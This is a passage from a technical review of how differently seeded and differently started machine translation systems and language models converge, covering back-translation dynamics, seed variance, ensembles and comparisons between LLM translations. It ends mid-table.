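Han and colleagues also replaced the machine-made example translations in the prompts with real ones, and report that the models converged to the same BLEU score. This is true of three of the four model sizes, which finished within 0.8 points of their counterparts. The exception is the 350-million-weight model, whose English-to-French score started about 5 points lower with real examples, for no obvious reason, and finished 2.1 points lower, so around 40 per cent of the gap remained. One run is not enough to tell whether this is chance.

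Changing the monolingual text had a larger effect than changing the starting translations, at least for the three bigger models. When Han and colleagues took half of the text from a broad web collection and the rest from their usual source, these models' English-to-French scores rose by 2.3 to 3.5 points. Better starting translations raised their scores by 0.7 to 1.3 points. All six runs in the German experiment used the same monolingual text, so that text is an obvious candidate for what they converged towards.

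This replication covers only half of the original finding, because Han and colleagues measured the quality of the models' translations but not their similarity. Their pairs of runs were also less independent. Both runs in each pair started with the weights of the same pretrained model, whereas the six runs of Artetxe and colleagues took only sentences from their starting systems.

*When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?* (Marchisio, Duh and Koehn, 2020) provides a second comparison. It repeated the unsupervised recipe for French and English with the neural stage of *An Effective Approach*, but started from an older version of the statistical system. In the published scores, the older version is 2.5 points weaker from French to English and 3.9 points weaker from English to French. The final systems were 2.1 and 0.8 points weaker, so most of the disadvantage remained from French to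 English but little of it from English to French. A trend across six systems therefore need not hold for any particular pair.

### The missing controls

The average of 49.3 between final systems can't be compared with a baseline, because there are no repeated runs from a single starting system. If such runs scored 65 against each other, the choice of starting system would have had a considerable effect on the final systems' wording.

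Nobody appears to have published that exact comparison, but there is indirect evidence that the seed alone makes a difference. In *Cross-model Back-translated Distillation for Unsupervised Machine Translation*, Nguyen, Joty and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of unsupervised translators that differed in their random seeds. They used one translator to turn English text into German, used either the same translator or the other one in the pair to turn it back into English, and compared the result with the original. The BLEU score was 75.3 when the same translator did both steps and 60.3 when the other translator did the second step. Across six translation directions, using the other translator lowered the score by 12 to 15 points.

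Each translator seems to have developed conventions that it could decode better than its twin could. But the drop from 75.3 to 60.3 can't be converted into a BLEU score between systems. Back-translation training directly rewards a translator for recovering text from its own output, so the 75.3 may be unusually high, and the 60.3 may still be compatible with quite similar translations.

Randomness can also enter before the handover. The unsupervised starting system depends on embeddings, and training these twice on the same text gives different results. This usually has little effect, but when Marchisio and colleagues used United Nations documents for French and general web text for English, one complete run scored 3.9 BLEU and a later one scored 17.4. Such large differences are much less likely in the German experiment, which used news in both languages, but it still has only one sample of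 each of its six starting systems.

The study also doesn't report how similar systems of equal quality are. The published averages cover all pairs of final systems, whose BLEU scores range from 25.0 to 29.6. A figure for the two systems that both scored 25.0 would be more informative, because a gap in quality couldn't explain their differences. The study has no comparison group with the same BLEU but a different training method, so it can't show how much of the similarity is due to iterative back-translation.

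BLEU can't show whether the final systems make the same errors of meaning, and Artetxe and colleagues did not ask human judges. In *On Systematic Style Differences between Unsupervised and Supervised MT* (2021), Marchisio, Freitag and Grangier compared two English-to-German systems with similar overall scores, 29.2 and 30.1, one trained with parallel text and the other without it. Professional translators rated them nearly equal in accuracy, but the system trained without parallel text scored 6 points higher on the part of the test that came from German originals and 3 points lower on the part that came from English originals. Two final systems that both score 25.0 could differ in a similar way, and a reader of both translations would notice.

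The experiment also covers only one pair of languages and one network design. English and German are related, share an alphabet and have billions of words of news text available. All six starting systems could translate to some extent. *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?* (2020) reports that iterative training cannot recover from an initial model that is too poor, however carefully the iterations are scheduled. The six German–English systems were all good enough for training to work, so the experiment does not show how poor a starting system can be before training fails.

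## Why back-translation loses the influence of its starting system, and when it does not

In the German–English experiment, the starting system supplies no text in the last 30 iterations. The two networks learn only from each other's output, so the starting system's mistakes could in principle pass between them forever. Many of these mistakes fade because of what each network learns to predict, but some kinds can survive any amount of further training.

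### The training loop

Lample, Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation*, set out the general recipe. Between German and English, it works like this:

1. Build a rough translator for each direction, and use ordinary text to learn what sentences in each language look like.
2. Translate real German sentences into English with the current German-to-English model.
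3. Train the English-to-German model to recover the original German sentences from these translations.
4. Do the same with the languages exchanged, starting from real English sentences.
5. Return to step 2 with the improved models.

*Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Initialized by Unsupervised Statistical Machine Translation* (Marie and Fujita, 2018) proposed using a statistical system to produce the first synthetic sentence pairs for training a neural one. The German–English experiment begins the same way, with six different systems producing the first pairs.

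The loss for steps 2 to 4 is

L_back = average of −log P(x | v(x)) over real German sentences x + average of −log P(y | u(y)) over real English sentences y

where v(x) is the current English translation of x, and u(y) is the current German translation of y. For example, the German-to-English model might turn "Der Hund schläft" into "The dog sleep". The English-to-German model reads this faulty English and tries to predict the correct German. The more probability it gives to the original sentence, the smaller the loss.

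The gradient only improves how well the model recovers the real sentence from its translation, which stays fixed during the update. Lample and colleagues saw no benefit from passing the gradient back through the model that produced the translation.

Their neural version has a second loss, which trains the network to restore a real sentence after some of its words are removed or reordered. This teaches it to write fluently in each language. The English-to-French system scored 25.1 BLEU with both losses and 0.0 with either one removed. Artetxe and colleagues use only back-translation, since their starting systems can already produce usable sentences.

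### Which mistakes disappear

The target sentences in back-translation are always real, so a network whose starting system produces clumsy word order learns to translate from that word order but not to produce it. After the handover, each network's inputs come from another network that was trained to produce only real sentences. All six German–English runs used the same news text for training, which made their phrasing more similar.

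Mistakes of meaning can also cancel out if the starting system makes them inconsistently. Suppose a text mentions dogs and cats equally often. The starting system translates "dog" correctly as "Hund" 60 per cent of the time and wrongly as "Katze" 40 per cent of the time, and it makes the opposite mistake for "cat" just as often. When a network is trained to translate back into English, "Hund" stands for "dog" in 60 per cent of the training examples where it appears. If the network always chooses the most likely answer, it correctly translates every "Hund" as "dog". If the starting system had been right only 40 per cent of the time, the network would translate every "Hund" as "cat".

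A network that draws its words at random according to their probabilities would instead keep the 60–40 split. The German–English experiment used a mixture, with half of the synthetic sentences from each method. In the dog-and-cat example, each round then moves the share of correct translations halfway towards 100 per cent if it is above 50, and halfway towards zero if it is below:

| Correct at the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
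|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 97.5% | 98.75% |
| 60% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% |

The gap between the first two rows halves every round, while the gap between the last two grows from 20 points to 90. Real sentences contain other clues, such as a nearby "barks", so real networks are unlikely to have such a sharp threshold. Still, the example shows how one training procedure can erase some starting differences and enlarge others.

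Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026), in *Back-Translation Still Matters*, tested self-distillation, in which a model trains with its own translations as the answers instead of the inputs. They used a language model with 3 billion weights that knew very little Odia, a language of eastern India. After three cycles of self-distillation, 99 per cent of its translations into Odia contained no Odia script, and most were in English. Its score on chrF++, a measure of overlap in short runs of characters and words, fell from 7.2 to 0.5 out of 100. Back-translation on the same monolingual sentences, also without any parallel text, raised the score to 19.4.

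Nothing outside the model corrects self-distillation, so it tends to reinforce the model's existing biases. Bathla and colleagues also sampled translations with a setting that favours likelier words. At that setting, a model that gives one word a probability of 60 per cent and another 40 per cent would choose the first about 79 per cent of the time. If it learned those proportions exactly, it would choose the first word almost every time in the second cycle.

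However, the answers do not have to be written by people. Google's Gemini model translated the sentences in the Odia collection from English, according to the collection's description. Back-translation could still use them to correct the model, because they came from outside the training loop. In Swahili, where some of the text came from web pages, self-distillation again made the model worse.

Statistical systems can instead get this correction from their separate model of the target language, which steers output towards fluent sentences. Marie and Fujita put the real sentences on the input side when they refined their statistical system, and found that this worked better than back-translation. With back-translation, the phrase table would fill up with ungrammatical phrases that never appear in the sentences the system has to translate.

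### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong translation

The back-translation loss rewards a translator for preserving enough information to recover the original sentence, even if the translation means something different. In *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?*, Kim, Graça and Ney point out that any one-to-one code can satisfy this loss. If every German sentence has its own English sentence, however unrelated, a network can learn to reverse the code and reach zero loss. There are about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ ways to match 100 sentences one-to-one with 100 others, and all of them can reach zero loss.

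The simplest code is to copy the input. If a network returns the German sentence unchanged when asked for English, recovering the German is trivial. Kim and colleagues saw copying in their weaker systems, which left Russian or Chinese words in their English output. They attribute it to the network detecting the input language and continuing to write in it. When they removed a label that identified the input language, a Russian-to-English system improved from 4.3 to 11.9 BLEU.

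To study the problem in isolation, they invented two tiny languages, one with only lowercase letters and the other with only capitals. The correct translation of "a b c" is "A B C", but a network that copies "a b c" can also reconstruct it perfectly. They trained small networks on 100 sentences in each language, and varied only the starting embeddings of the letters:

| Starting embeddings of "a" and "A" | Runs that learned to change case | Runs with zero reconstruction loss |
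|---|---|---|
| The same | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Separate | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

If the starting embeddings made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand such experiments. When "a" and "A" begin with the same embedding, the network cannot distinguish the two cases, so it has to rely on the instruction about which language to write. Both groups had the same training data and final reconstruction loss, but the starting embeddings largely determined which function the networks learned.

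A second loss that rewards fluency rules out many codes, including most random pairings of sentences. It is much less effective against consistent mistakes between words that appear in similar contexts. If one network always translates "vier" (four) as "eight", and the other always translates "eight" as "vier", the German sentence comes back unchanged and the English sentence in between is fluent. Kim and colleagues found this kind of error when their system turned a German headline about four maps into "Eight things".

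Lample and colleagues give an example of how long such a mistake can last. The French word "langue" can mean either "language" or "tongue". Their first phrase table gave "language" a probability of 0.92 and "tongue" only 0.0005. In a test sentence about a protein in ice cream that reacts with the tongue, their statistical system still wrote "language" after four rounds of back-translation, and their neural system did the same at the end of its training. In a phrase table learned from parallel text, the probability of "tongue" was 15 times as high.

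Artetxe and colleagues suspected that a starting system's vocabulary and accuracy of meaning matter more than its fluency. This fits how the loss works, since training on real target sentences can correct bad phrasing much more easily than a consistent mistranslation. Their evidence was that the rule-based program led to a better final system than two starting systems with slightly higher initial scores. The difference might be chance, since there was only one run from each.

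Even a little parallel text rules out many wrong mappings between languages. Bathla and colleagues combined back-translation with repeated training on a small set of translated sentence pairs. The chrF++ score for translation into Odia was 19.4 with no pairs, 36.2 with 100 and 41.3 with 1,000. Training on the 1,000 pairs without back-translation gave only 25.1. The pairs remained in use throughout training, so these results reflect continuing correction as well as a better start.

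### Round-trip rewards

Some recent systems train a model to maximise a score on the round trip, instead of using the round trip to produce training pairs. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (Attia and Fikri, 2026) started with NLLB, a model already trained to translate among about 200 languages. The model translated each English sentence into another language and back several times. Training then made the reconstructions closest to the original English, as measured by chrF++, more likely. Both directions share one set of weights, so this also changed the translations out of English.

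With the smaller of two models, chrF++ scores for translation from English rose from 20.7 to 24.0 for Wolof and from 18.0 to 22.5 for Dyula, two West African languages. The method averaged 36.5 over six languages, compared with 36.2 for ordinary back-translation. With the larger model, back-translation scored slightly higher, at 38.4 compared with 38.2.

A model that copied the English sentence instead of translating it would get the highest possible reward here too, and the training used no real Wolof or Dyula text that could correct this. Attia and Fikri therefore scored the intermediate translations with separate models of each language. By these scores, the translations were more natural after training in five of the six languages. NLLB could already translate to some extent, so training started near the correct solution. The training also penalised large departures from a recent copy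 of the model, which may have helped to keep the model near that solution.

The choice of score mattered a great deal. When Attia and Fikri rewarded the model with BLEURT, a neural network that judges how similar two sentences are, the BLEURT score rose but the quality of translations into Central Aymara collapsed. The model had learned to produce outputs that BLEURT rated too highly. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes TRANS-ZERO, a translation system that also scores round trips with BLEURT and uses the scores to search among candidate translations, with no parallel text. The Aymara result is a reason to check such a system against human translations.

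None of this work measures whether separate runs produce similar translations, although Bathla and colleagues report stable scores in Odia across three random seeds.

### When text alone determines the translation

Unsupervised translation often works despite all these possible codes, so ordinary text must contain information that favours the right one. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) studies mathematically how much information is needed. It was motivated by the question of whether whale communication, which has no parallel text, could be translated.

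A few sentences about what eats what illustrate the idea. The English sentences are "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea" (small shrimp-like animals). The Welsh sentences are "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". "Bwytaodd" is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only "siarc" appears twice in one sentence, as "sharks" does in English, so it must be "shark". It follows that "eog" is "salmon" and "bennog" is "herring".

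Without the sentence about sharks eating sharks, the Welsh text would contain only a chain of three animals, which fits the English chain of four in two places. The Welsh animals could be shark, salmon and herring, or salmon, herring and mysidacea, and a million more sentences repeating the same facts would not settle which.

Goldwasser and colleagues generalise this example to random networks of facts. Suppose that the target language has n things to talk about and the source language has r of them. Each thing in the target language takes part in d facts on average, and α measures how well the two languages' facts agree, from 0 to 1. The learner sees m source sentences and chooses the translator whose output is most plausible in the target language. With at least 99 per cent probability, its error rate is at most a constant times

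log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m)

The second term shrinks as the amount of text grows, but the first stays the same, so some ambiguity can remain even with unlimited text. The first term is small if the language is rich in facts or the agreement is high. If the agreement halves, each thing needs four times as many facts to keep this term the same.

The second model assumes that some sentences are nonsense in any language, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", and assumes nothing about grammar. A wrong translator will eventually produce one of these sentences. If a tenth of all possible sentences are nonsense and a translator gets 100 sentences wrong, its chance of avoiding nonsense is about 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 1 in 38,000. The number of sentences needed to eliminate the wrong translators grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

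These results are about which translator fits the text best, and they don't show that back-translation will find it. The learner in the theory compares all possible translators, which is impossible in practice, while back-translation makes small changes to one starting system. The theory's models are also deliberately simple.

Even so, results from real systems are consistent with common ground being important. Kim and colleagues trained a German-to-English system on news in both languages, and it scored 23.3 BLEU. When they replaced the German news with political documents from the United Nations, the score fell to 11.5. The same change lowered the Russian-to-English score from 11.9 to 2.3.

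More text did not make up for a poor match between the two languages' texts. An English-to-Chinese system scored 15.1 when trained on 1.7 million sentences of web news in each language, from similar years. It scored only 1.9 with 28.6 million sentences in each language, when the Chinese news came from an earlier period and mostly from traditional news agencies. Kim and colleagues used the same text to prepare the starting weights, so the mismatch may have harmed those weights as well as the later training.

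### How fast the start fades

About 27 per cent of a difference in starting quality remained at the end of the German–English experiment. No scores from the middle of training have been published, so we can only use simple models to illustrate how the rest might have disappeared.

Suppose a difference between two runs shrinks by the same factor ρ in each of the 30 iterations after the starting system drops out. Then ρ³⁰ = 0.27, so ρ is about 0.957. The difference shrinks by about 4 per cent in each iteration and halves every 16 iterations. Another 30 iterations would leave 0.27 × 0.27, or about 7 per cent. If the difference instead began shrinking at the first iteration, ρ would be about 0.978, and another 30 iterations would leave 14 per cent.

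A second model includes a permanent part c that never disappears:

difference after t iterations = c + (1 − c)ρᵗ

With c = 0.2 and ρ = 0.922, this also gives 27 per cent after 30 iterations. The two models make different predictions for other times:

| Iterations after the handover | All of it fades | A fifth is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 52% | 44% |
| 30 | 27% | 27% |
| 60 | 7% | 21% |

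Both models fit the published scores equally well. The English–French results of Han and colleagues do not distinguish them either. In those comparisons, between 9 and 25 per cent of the starting gap remained after 40 iterations. This range includes both the first model's prediction of 17 per cent and the second's of 23 per cent, although neither model was designed for that experiment.

Longer training would be a better test. If the starting systems were 10 BLEU points apart, the gap 60 iterations after the handover would be 0.7 points in the first model and 2.1 in the second. Repeated runs can easily differ by a point, so the test would need several runs from each starting system.

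Results from the statistical systems of Lample and colleagues provide some evidence that part of the starting system's influence is permanent. Their French-to-English system scored 17.5 before back-translation, then 26.2, 26.8, 26.9 and 27.2 after each of four rounds, so most of the improvement came in the first round. When they deliberately made the initial phrase table worse, additional rounds only partly made up for it. A consistent mistake like the one with "langue" is a plausible reason. However, these systems learn quite differently from neural networks, and Lample and colleagues leave open when the loop is guaranteed to converge at all.

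### Starts that training cannot repair

Marchisio and colleagues found the clearest failures when they repeated the early stages of unsupervised training with different kinds of text. These stages learn embeddings for each language and align them to form a dictionary. The researchers measured the percentage of entries in a reference dictionary of 2,000 word pairs that each run got right.

Repeated runs all scored between 48.0 and 50.2 per cent when the French and English texts were translations of the same United Nations documents. When the French and English texts came from separate parts of that collection, the scores were lower but just as stable, between 37.9 and 39.1 per cent. When Marchisio and colleagues instead paired United Nations documents in French with general web text in English, five of the ten runs scored below 0.1 per cent and the other five scored above 15 per cent, so none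 was close to the average of about 8 per cent. Russian–English runs on general web text split in the same way, with five below 0.3 per cent and six above 21 per cent.

The two complete French–English runs already mentioned, which scored 3.9 and 17.4 BLEU, came from opposite groups, with dictionary accuracies of 0.0 and 17.1 per cent. Repeating only the alignment step with the same embeddings gave stable results, so the split must come from small random differences in how the embeddings formed. Later back-translation did not make the two runs converge.

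Kim and colleagues found that more data did not make up for a poor starting network. They pretrained one German–English network on 10,000 sentences of general text and another on 20 million. They then trained both to translate, using between 10,000 and 20 million monolingual sentences. The first never translated reasonably well with any amount of data. The second reached 20 BLEU with only 100,000 sentences and was close to its best with a million.

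These results suggest that training has several basins, which are sets of starting points that lead to the same kind of solution. In the example with dogs and cats, starting points of 60 and 90 per cent belong to one basin and 40 per cent belongs to another. Back-translation seems to reduce differences within a basin, but it does not reliably move a run from a bad basin to a good one.

Which basin a system ends up in probably depends less on its starting BLEU score than on whether its correct translations outweigh its consistent mistakes, and BLEU is only a rough guide to that. The weakest system in the German–English experiment started at 15.2 BLEU from German to English, but others have recovered from much lower scores. For example, back-translation improved a Russian-to-English system built by Lample and colleagues from 8.1 to 16.6.

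There may also be more than two kinds of outcome. Lample and colleagues trained English-to-French networks with three sets of starting embeddings for the same type of word pieces. The networks scored 25.1 when the embeddings came from combined text in both languages, 22.0 when they came from each language separately and were then aligned, and 10.5 when they were random. The network with the random start translated poorly but was not useless. French and English share many word pieces, and a shared piece has the same embedding in both languages even when that embedding is random, which may have given the network some correct matches to build on.

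For some languages, none of the starting systems that researchers tried was good enough for back-translation to work. Marchisio and colleagues scored 0.2 BLEU from Sinhala to English and 0.4 from Nepali to English. Using all their monolingual text, Kim and colleagues stayed below 3 BLEU in both directions between English and Chinese, Kazakh or Gujarati. These languages are all very different from English, and the available text in the two languages often differed in subject or style.

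The strong convergence in the German–English experiment therefore applies to starting systems that were already in a good basin. From German to English, the six systems began up to 17.3 BLEU points apart and finished within 4.6 points of each other. The two mismatched French–English runs used the same text and procedure, but random differences in their embeddings were enough to make them finish 13.5 points apart.

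## Translation systems trained separately at equal quality

The exchange between the two networks in iterative back-translation might be what pushes different runs towards similar translations. Supervised training has no such exchange, because each network learns from a fixed set of human translations, so comparing supervised runs shows how much similarity arises without it.

### Equal scores from different seeds

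Changing the random seed barely affects how well a supervised translation model performs. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, loss on a news test varied by about 0.003 across seeds. A difference of that size means one network gives the words of the human translation a probability about 0.3 per cent higher, on average, than another does.

BLEU scores vary more, but still not by much. *SimulS2ST-Omni* (2026) presents a system that translates speech between English and Chinese while the speaker is still talking. Its BLEU scores had standard deviations of at most 0.68 across three seeds, while the two designs it compares differed by up to about 4.5 points.

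Two networks with the same loss can produce different translations. Suppose human translators use "begin" and "start" equally often in some context. One network gives "begin" a probability of 0.6 and "start" 0.4, and another reverses these probabilities. Both have an average loss of 0.71 on this word. But if each outputs its more likely word, the first always produces "begin" and the second always produces "start".

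Equal loss does not guarantee equal BLEU. *Scaling Laws* compared networks with extra layers in the encoder, which reads the source sentence, to networks with extra layers in the decoder, which writes the translation. At similar losses, the networks with larger encoders translated better. The researchers released their models' generated text, so others may be able to compare translations from different seeds without training new models.

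### How much the wording varies

Few translation studies report BLEU between the outputs of runs that differ only in seed. The clearest figures are in an appendix to *Data Diversification*, where Nguyen and colleagues compared three English-to-German networks with each other and two English-to-French networks with each other. The test set was the news sentences for which Ott and colleagues had collected ten human translations each.

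| Average BLEU between translations | English to German | English to French |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable translations from one network | 73.0 | 77.1 |
| Networks with different seeds | 57.1 | 70.1 |
| Human translators | 35.5 | 46.5 |

The networks scored about as well as the people against the human translations (69.5 versus 69.6 in German, 77.0 versus 76.9 in French). But the networks' translations overlapped with each other far more than the people's did, so machine translators can share a lot of optional wording without any back-translation loop. Translations from two networks still differ more from each other than the top few translations from a single network do, so the networks are not interchangeable.

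These figures are the nearest substitute for the baseline missing from the experiment with six starting systems. The final English-to-German systems in that experiment overlapped less, at 42.9, but they also translated less well.

Networks trained from different seeds produce identical translations less often than the BLEU figures might suggest. Nguyen and colleagues found that 22 per cent of translations of the training text were duplicates for English and French, and 14 per cent for English and German. In the English–French data, each original sentence pair led to four synthetic ones, so about 1.1 of every five pairs were duplicates. Even if all of these came from two networks agreeing, the networks would have given identical translations for only about 55 per cent of sentences. The same reasoning gives an upper limit of about a quarter for English and German. All the networks had seen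 the same human translations of these sentences during training.

Small differences can add up to this much variation because each word affects the words after it. If two networks given the same beginning produce the same next word 95 per cent of the time, they will produce the same 25-word sentence only about 28 per cent of the time.

Other measurements by Nguyen and colleagues suggest that networks rarely disagree strongly about the next word. In smaller English-to-German networks, each network gave its most probable next word an average probability of 0.76. When the researchers averaged the networks' probabilities, the most probable word still had 0.75. If two networks gave different words a probability of 0.9, no word could have an average above 0.5. The networks therefore seem to disagree mostly where several words are about equally likely.

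### Evidence from combining networks

An ensemble averages several networks' probabilities for the next word and uses the averages to write the translation. Denkowski and Neubig (2017), in *Stronger Baselines for Trustable Results in Neural Machine Translation*, trained three networks independently for each of five translation tasks. Ensembles of the three scored 2.3 to 2.9 BLEU points higher than single networks. Nguyen and colleagues gained 1.0 to 1.8 points by combining seven networks.

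If the networks were identical, averaging their predictions would change nothing. An ensemble's loss is lower than the average loss of its members unless they all give the correct word the same probability. For example, suppose two networks give the correct next word probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. Their losses are 0.11 and 0.92, which average 0.51. The ensemble gives the word a probability of 0.65, so its loss is 0.43.

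A gain in BLEU also shows that the networks differ, but not how often. Some of the gain may come from differences in confidence. Two networks could rank the same word first at every step and still produce a better translation together, because beam search compares the probabilities of whole sentences. The networks may also share many mistakes that an ensemble cannot correct, since a wrong word that every network ranks first also ranks first in their average.

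Denkowski and Neubig found that making networks more alike can reduce the benefit of combining them in an ensemble. They gave each network a draft translation from an older statistical system as extra input. From Czech to English, the draft raised a single network's score by 0.8 points but an ensemble's score by only 0.3. From English to French, it raised the single network's score by 0.1 and lowered the ensemble's by 0.7. They attribute this to the draft pulling all the networks towards the same choices.

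Nguyen and colleagues tested whether different initial weights contribute to this useful variety. They trained a new network, rather than an ensemble, on the original sentence pairs plus translations made by two earlier networks, one for each direction. When all three networks started with the same initial weights, the new one still beat a network trained on the original pairs alone, but by less than when each started with its own.

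This suggests that a network learns more from the translations of a network that started from different initial weights. But the three networks also differed in their training data or translation direction, so the test does not show how far apart two otherwise identical runs would end up. Nguyen and colleagues also tested their method without dropout, another source of randomness. It still added 1.8 points in both directions, compared with 1.5 and 1.8 with dropout, so dropout does not seem to be an important source of the variety.

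### One network on nearly identical sentences

A single translation system can also be inconsistent when the input barely changes. In *The Unreasonable Volatility of Neural Machine Translation Models*, Fadaee and Monz (2020) made about 10,000 small changes to German and English test sentences by removing an adverb, inserting a common word, raising a number by at most five or changing a person's gender. Each change should have affected only a word or two of the translation.

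A Transformer's translation changed substantially in 13 per cent of cases, and an older type of network's did in 18 per cent. A change counted as substantial if it affected more than ten word pieces, spread over a stretch of more than ten. In a sentence about a coach accident, one of the two networks first wrote about "43 senior citizens as passengers". When the number in the German changed to 45, it wrote about "a 45-year-old coach as a passenger". Human annotators checked a sample of 400 cases and found that translation quality changed in 19 per cent of them for the Transformer and 26 per cent for the older network.

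If replacing 43 with 45 can change a network's wording, a small difference in weights presumably can too. Some of the disagreement between seeds may therefore come from cases where two wordings score almost equally, and not from stable differences between the networks.

Fadaee and Monz's figures are a rough guide to this background instability, but they cannot be subtracted from the differences between seeds, because a network that uses beam search normally gives the same translation whenever it receives exactly the same sentence. A proper comparison would measure the effects of a new seed and of a trivial edit on the same sentences.

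### With and without parallel text

Systems of the same overall quality can translate differently if they were trained on different data. In their style study, Marchisio and colleagues made a supervised and an unsupervised system about equally good by training the supervised one on only 329,000 sentence pairs. The unsupervised one learned from 165 million English and 226 million German sentences, none of them paired.

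| Measure | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU on the whole test | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Human rating of accuracy, on a six-point scale | 3.89 | 3.82 |
| BLEU on text originally written in English | 34.0 | 30.9 |
| BLEU on text originally written in German | 21.1 | 27.1 |
| Perplexity, model of natural German | 72.7 | 67.0 |
| Perplexity, model of machine-translated German | 41.1 | 58.2 |

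People had translated part of the test from German into English. The systems translated this English back into German, and their output was scored against the original. The unsupervised system's advantage on this part suggests that its German was closer to what Germans write when they are not translating.

The ratings of individual sentences differed too. Marchisio and colleagues sorted the accuracy ratings into low, medium and high. The two systems' translations fell into the same group for 56 per cent of sentences, compared with about 37 per cent expected by chance. The chance-corrected agreement was about 0.31. The systems often did well on different sentences, despite their almost identical averages. Inconsistent judgements by the raters would also lower the agreement, so it probably overstates the difference between the systems.

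To compare sentence structure, Marchisio and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, then counted the edits needed to turn a system's sequence into that of the human translation and divided by the length. Across all sentences, the two systems were about equally far from the human translations, at 0.280 and 0.287. The supervised system was closer on sentences where both systems' translations were rated highly for accuracy, at 0.255 compared with 0.296, while the unsupervised system was closer on sentences with low ratings.

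The last two rows of the table show naturalness, measured by perplexity. Perplexity is how unexpected a text is to a language model, and it is lower for text that resembles the model's training data. The unsupervised system's output was more like natural German and much less like machine-translated German.

These differences could come from the data or from the training method, so Marchisio and colleagues trained two more systems. One was supervised and learned from original German sentences paired with machine-translated English. Its perplexities were 69.8 and 50.7, roughly halfway between those of the first two systems. The other was unsupervised and learned only from machine-translated text, and its output still looked more natural than the original supervised system's. Marchisio and colleagues conclude that the data and the method both matter.

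It is hard to tell how much each contributes, because the additional systems were also better translators, with BLEU scores of 35.4 and 33.4. Quality itself affects perplexity, and a stronger supervised system (BLEU 40.9) had a perplexity of only 54.4 under the model of natural German. That model was also trained on the same collection of German news as the unsupervised system, so some of the apparent naturalness may just be a match with that collection's style.

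The differences between the supervised and unsupervised systems were useful. Marchisio and colleagues used both to translate 24 million German sentences into English, as extra training data for a new English-to-German system. The new system was rated 58.6 out of 100 for accuracy when trained with a mixture of the two sets of translations, compared with 56.1 with supervised translations alone and 54.8 with unsupervised ones alone. The mixture included only unsupervised translations to which a supervised system assigned a fairly high probability. A random half-and-half mixture did not improve BLEU.

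*Do GPTs Produce Less Literal Translations?* (2023) found a similar difference in style between an early OpenAI language model, text-davinci-003, and the best specialised systems in a 2022 translation contest. In one comparison across four language pairs, automatic quality scores were very close, but the language model left more source words without a direct counterpart in the translation for all four pairs and changed the word order more for three.

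### Translations by large language models

There is little published evidence on how alike the translations of different large language models are. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, provide some figures for systems in a 2023 contest. They chose pairs of systems that an automatic quality measure could not reliably tell apart, then calculated BLEU between the two systems in each pair. These are the English-to-German results:

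| Pair | BLEU between them |
|---|---|
| Two online services (Y and A) | 62.0 |
| Two online services (M and G) | 56.3 |
| GPT-4 and an online service (W) | 53.1 |
| NLLB and Lan-BridgeMT | 44.3 |
| GPT-4 and the human reference | 39.3 |

GPT-4's translations were much closer to another machine's than to a human translation of similar measured quality. From Chinese to English, the overlap ranged from 31.2 to 62.2. The two pairs with the least overlap were the pairs that translated worst, so quality may explain part of that range. Quality explains less of the range in German, where GPT-4 and the human reference ranked second and third but had the lowest overlap. Song and colleagues chose some pairs for high overlap and others for low overlap, so the average overlap would not describe translation systems in general.

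BLEU may also make language models look more different than they are. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared models' answers to questions on a scale where a score near 1 means different models' answers are about as close to each other as repeated answers from one model. The score was 0.905 using a measure of meaning and 0.341 using BLEU. Translations probably differ even less in meaning than these answers do, because the source sentence largely determines what a translation should say.

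Two studies of Pali, the classical language of early Buddhist scriptures, look at style and errors. *PaliBench* (2026) compared the output of ten language models with several published human translations. For eight of the models, Bodhi's translation was the closest match on 63 to 74 per cent of passages. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro leaned more towards Sujato's.

*PaliBench* interprets this as convergence on a conservative, academic style. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that Bodhi's wording may lie in the middle of the human versions, which would often make it the closest match even for translations that have little in common with each other. *PaliBench* considers this unlikely to be the whole explanation, and suggests that models trained on a wider range of translations might preserve more variety.

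The models' serious errors seem less alike than their style. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) used an automatic score to flag unusual translations by four language models, then had another language model judge them. It found 150 passages in which at least one flagged translation contained a major error. Only one model had such an error in 132 of these passages, two did in 17, three did in one, and all four did in none. When minor errors were included, 24 per cent of affected passages had errors from more than one model, up from 12 per cent.

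The true overlap could be higher, because the judge checked only translations that the automatic score had flagged. A mistake that several models made might have gone unnoticed in some of them. The count also doesn't show whether two models that failed on the same passage made the same mistake.

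## Language models trained from different seeds and by different companies

Given the beginning of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Unlike a translation model, it has no source sentence to limit what comes next, so separately trained language models have more room to differ. Researchers have compared small models that differ only in their random seed and commercial models that differ in almost everything.

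### Four phases of training

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, extended an openly published family of language models, Pythia, to ten seeds in each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. All fifty runs learned from the Pile, a collection of about 300 billion tokens of English text, in 143,000 steps. The seed determined both the initial weights and the order and grouping of the text.

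Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, took five of the ten seeds in each size and followed them through training. At 4,662 positions in text kept out of training, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities of models of the same size. It did not simply fall:

| Phase | Training steps | Divergence between seeds | What the models produce |
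|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Nearly equal probabilities for all tokens |
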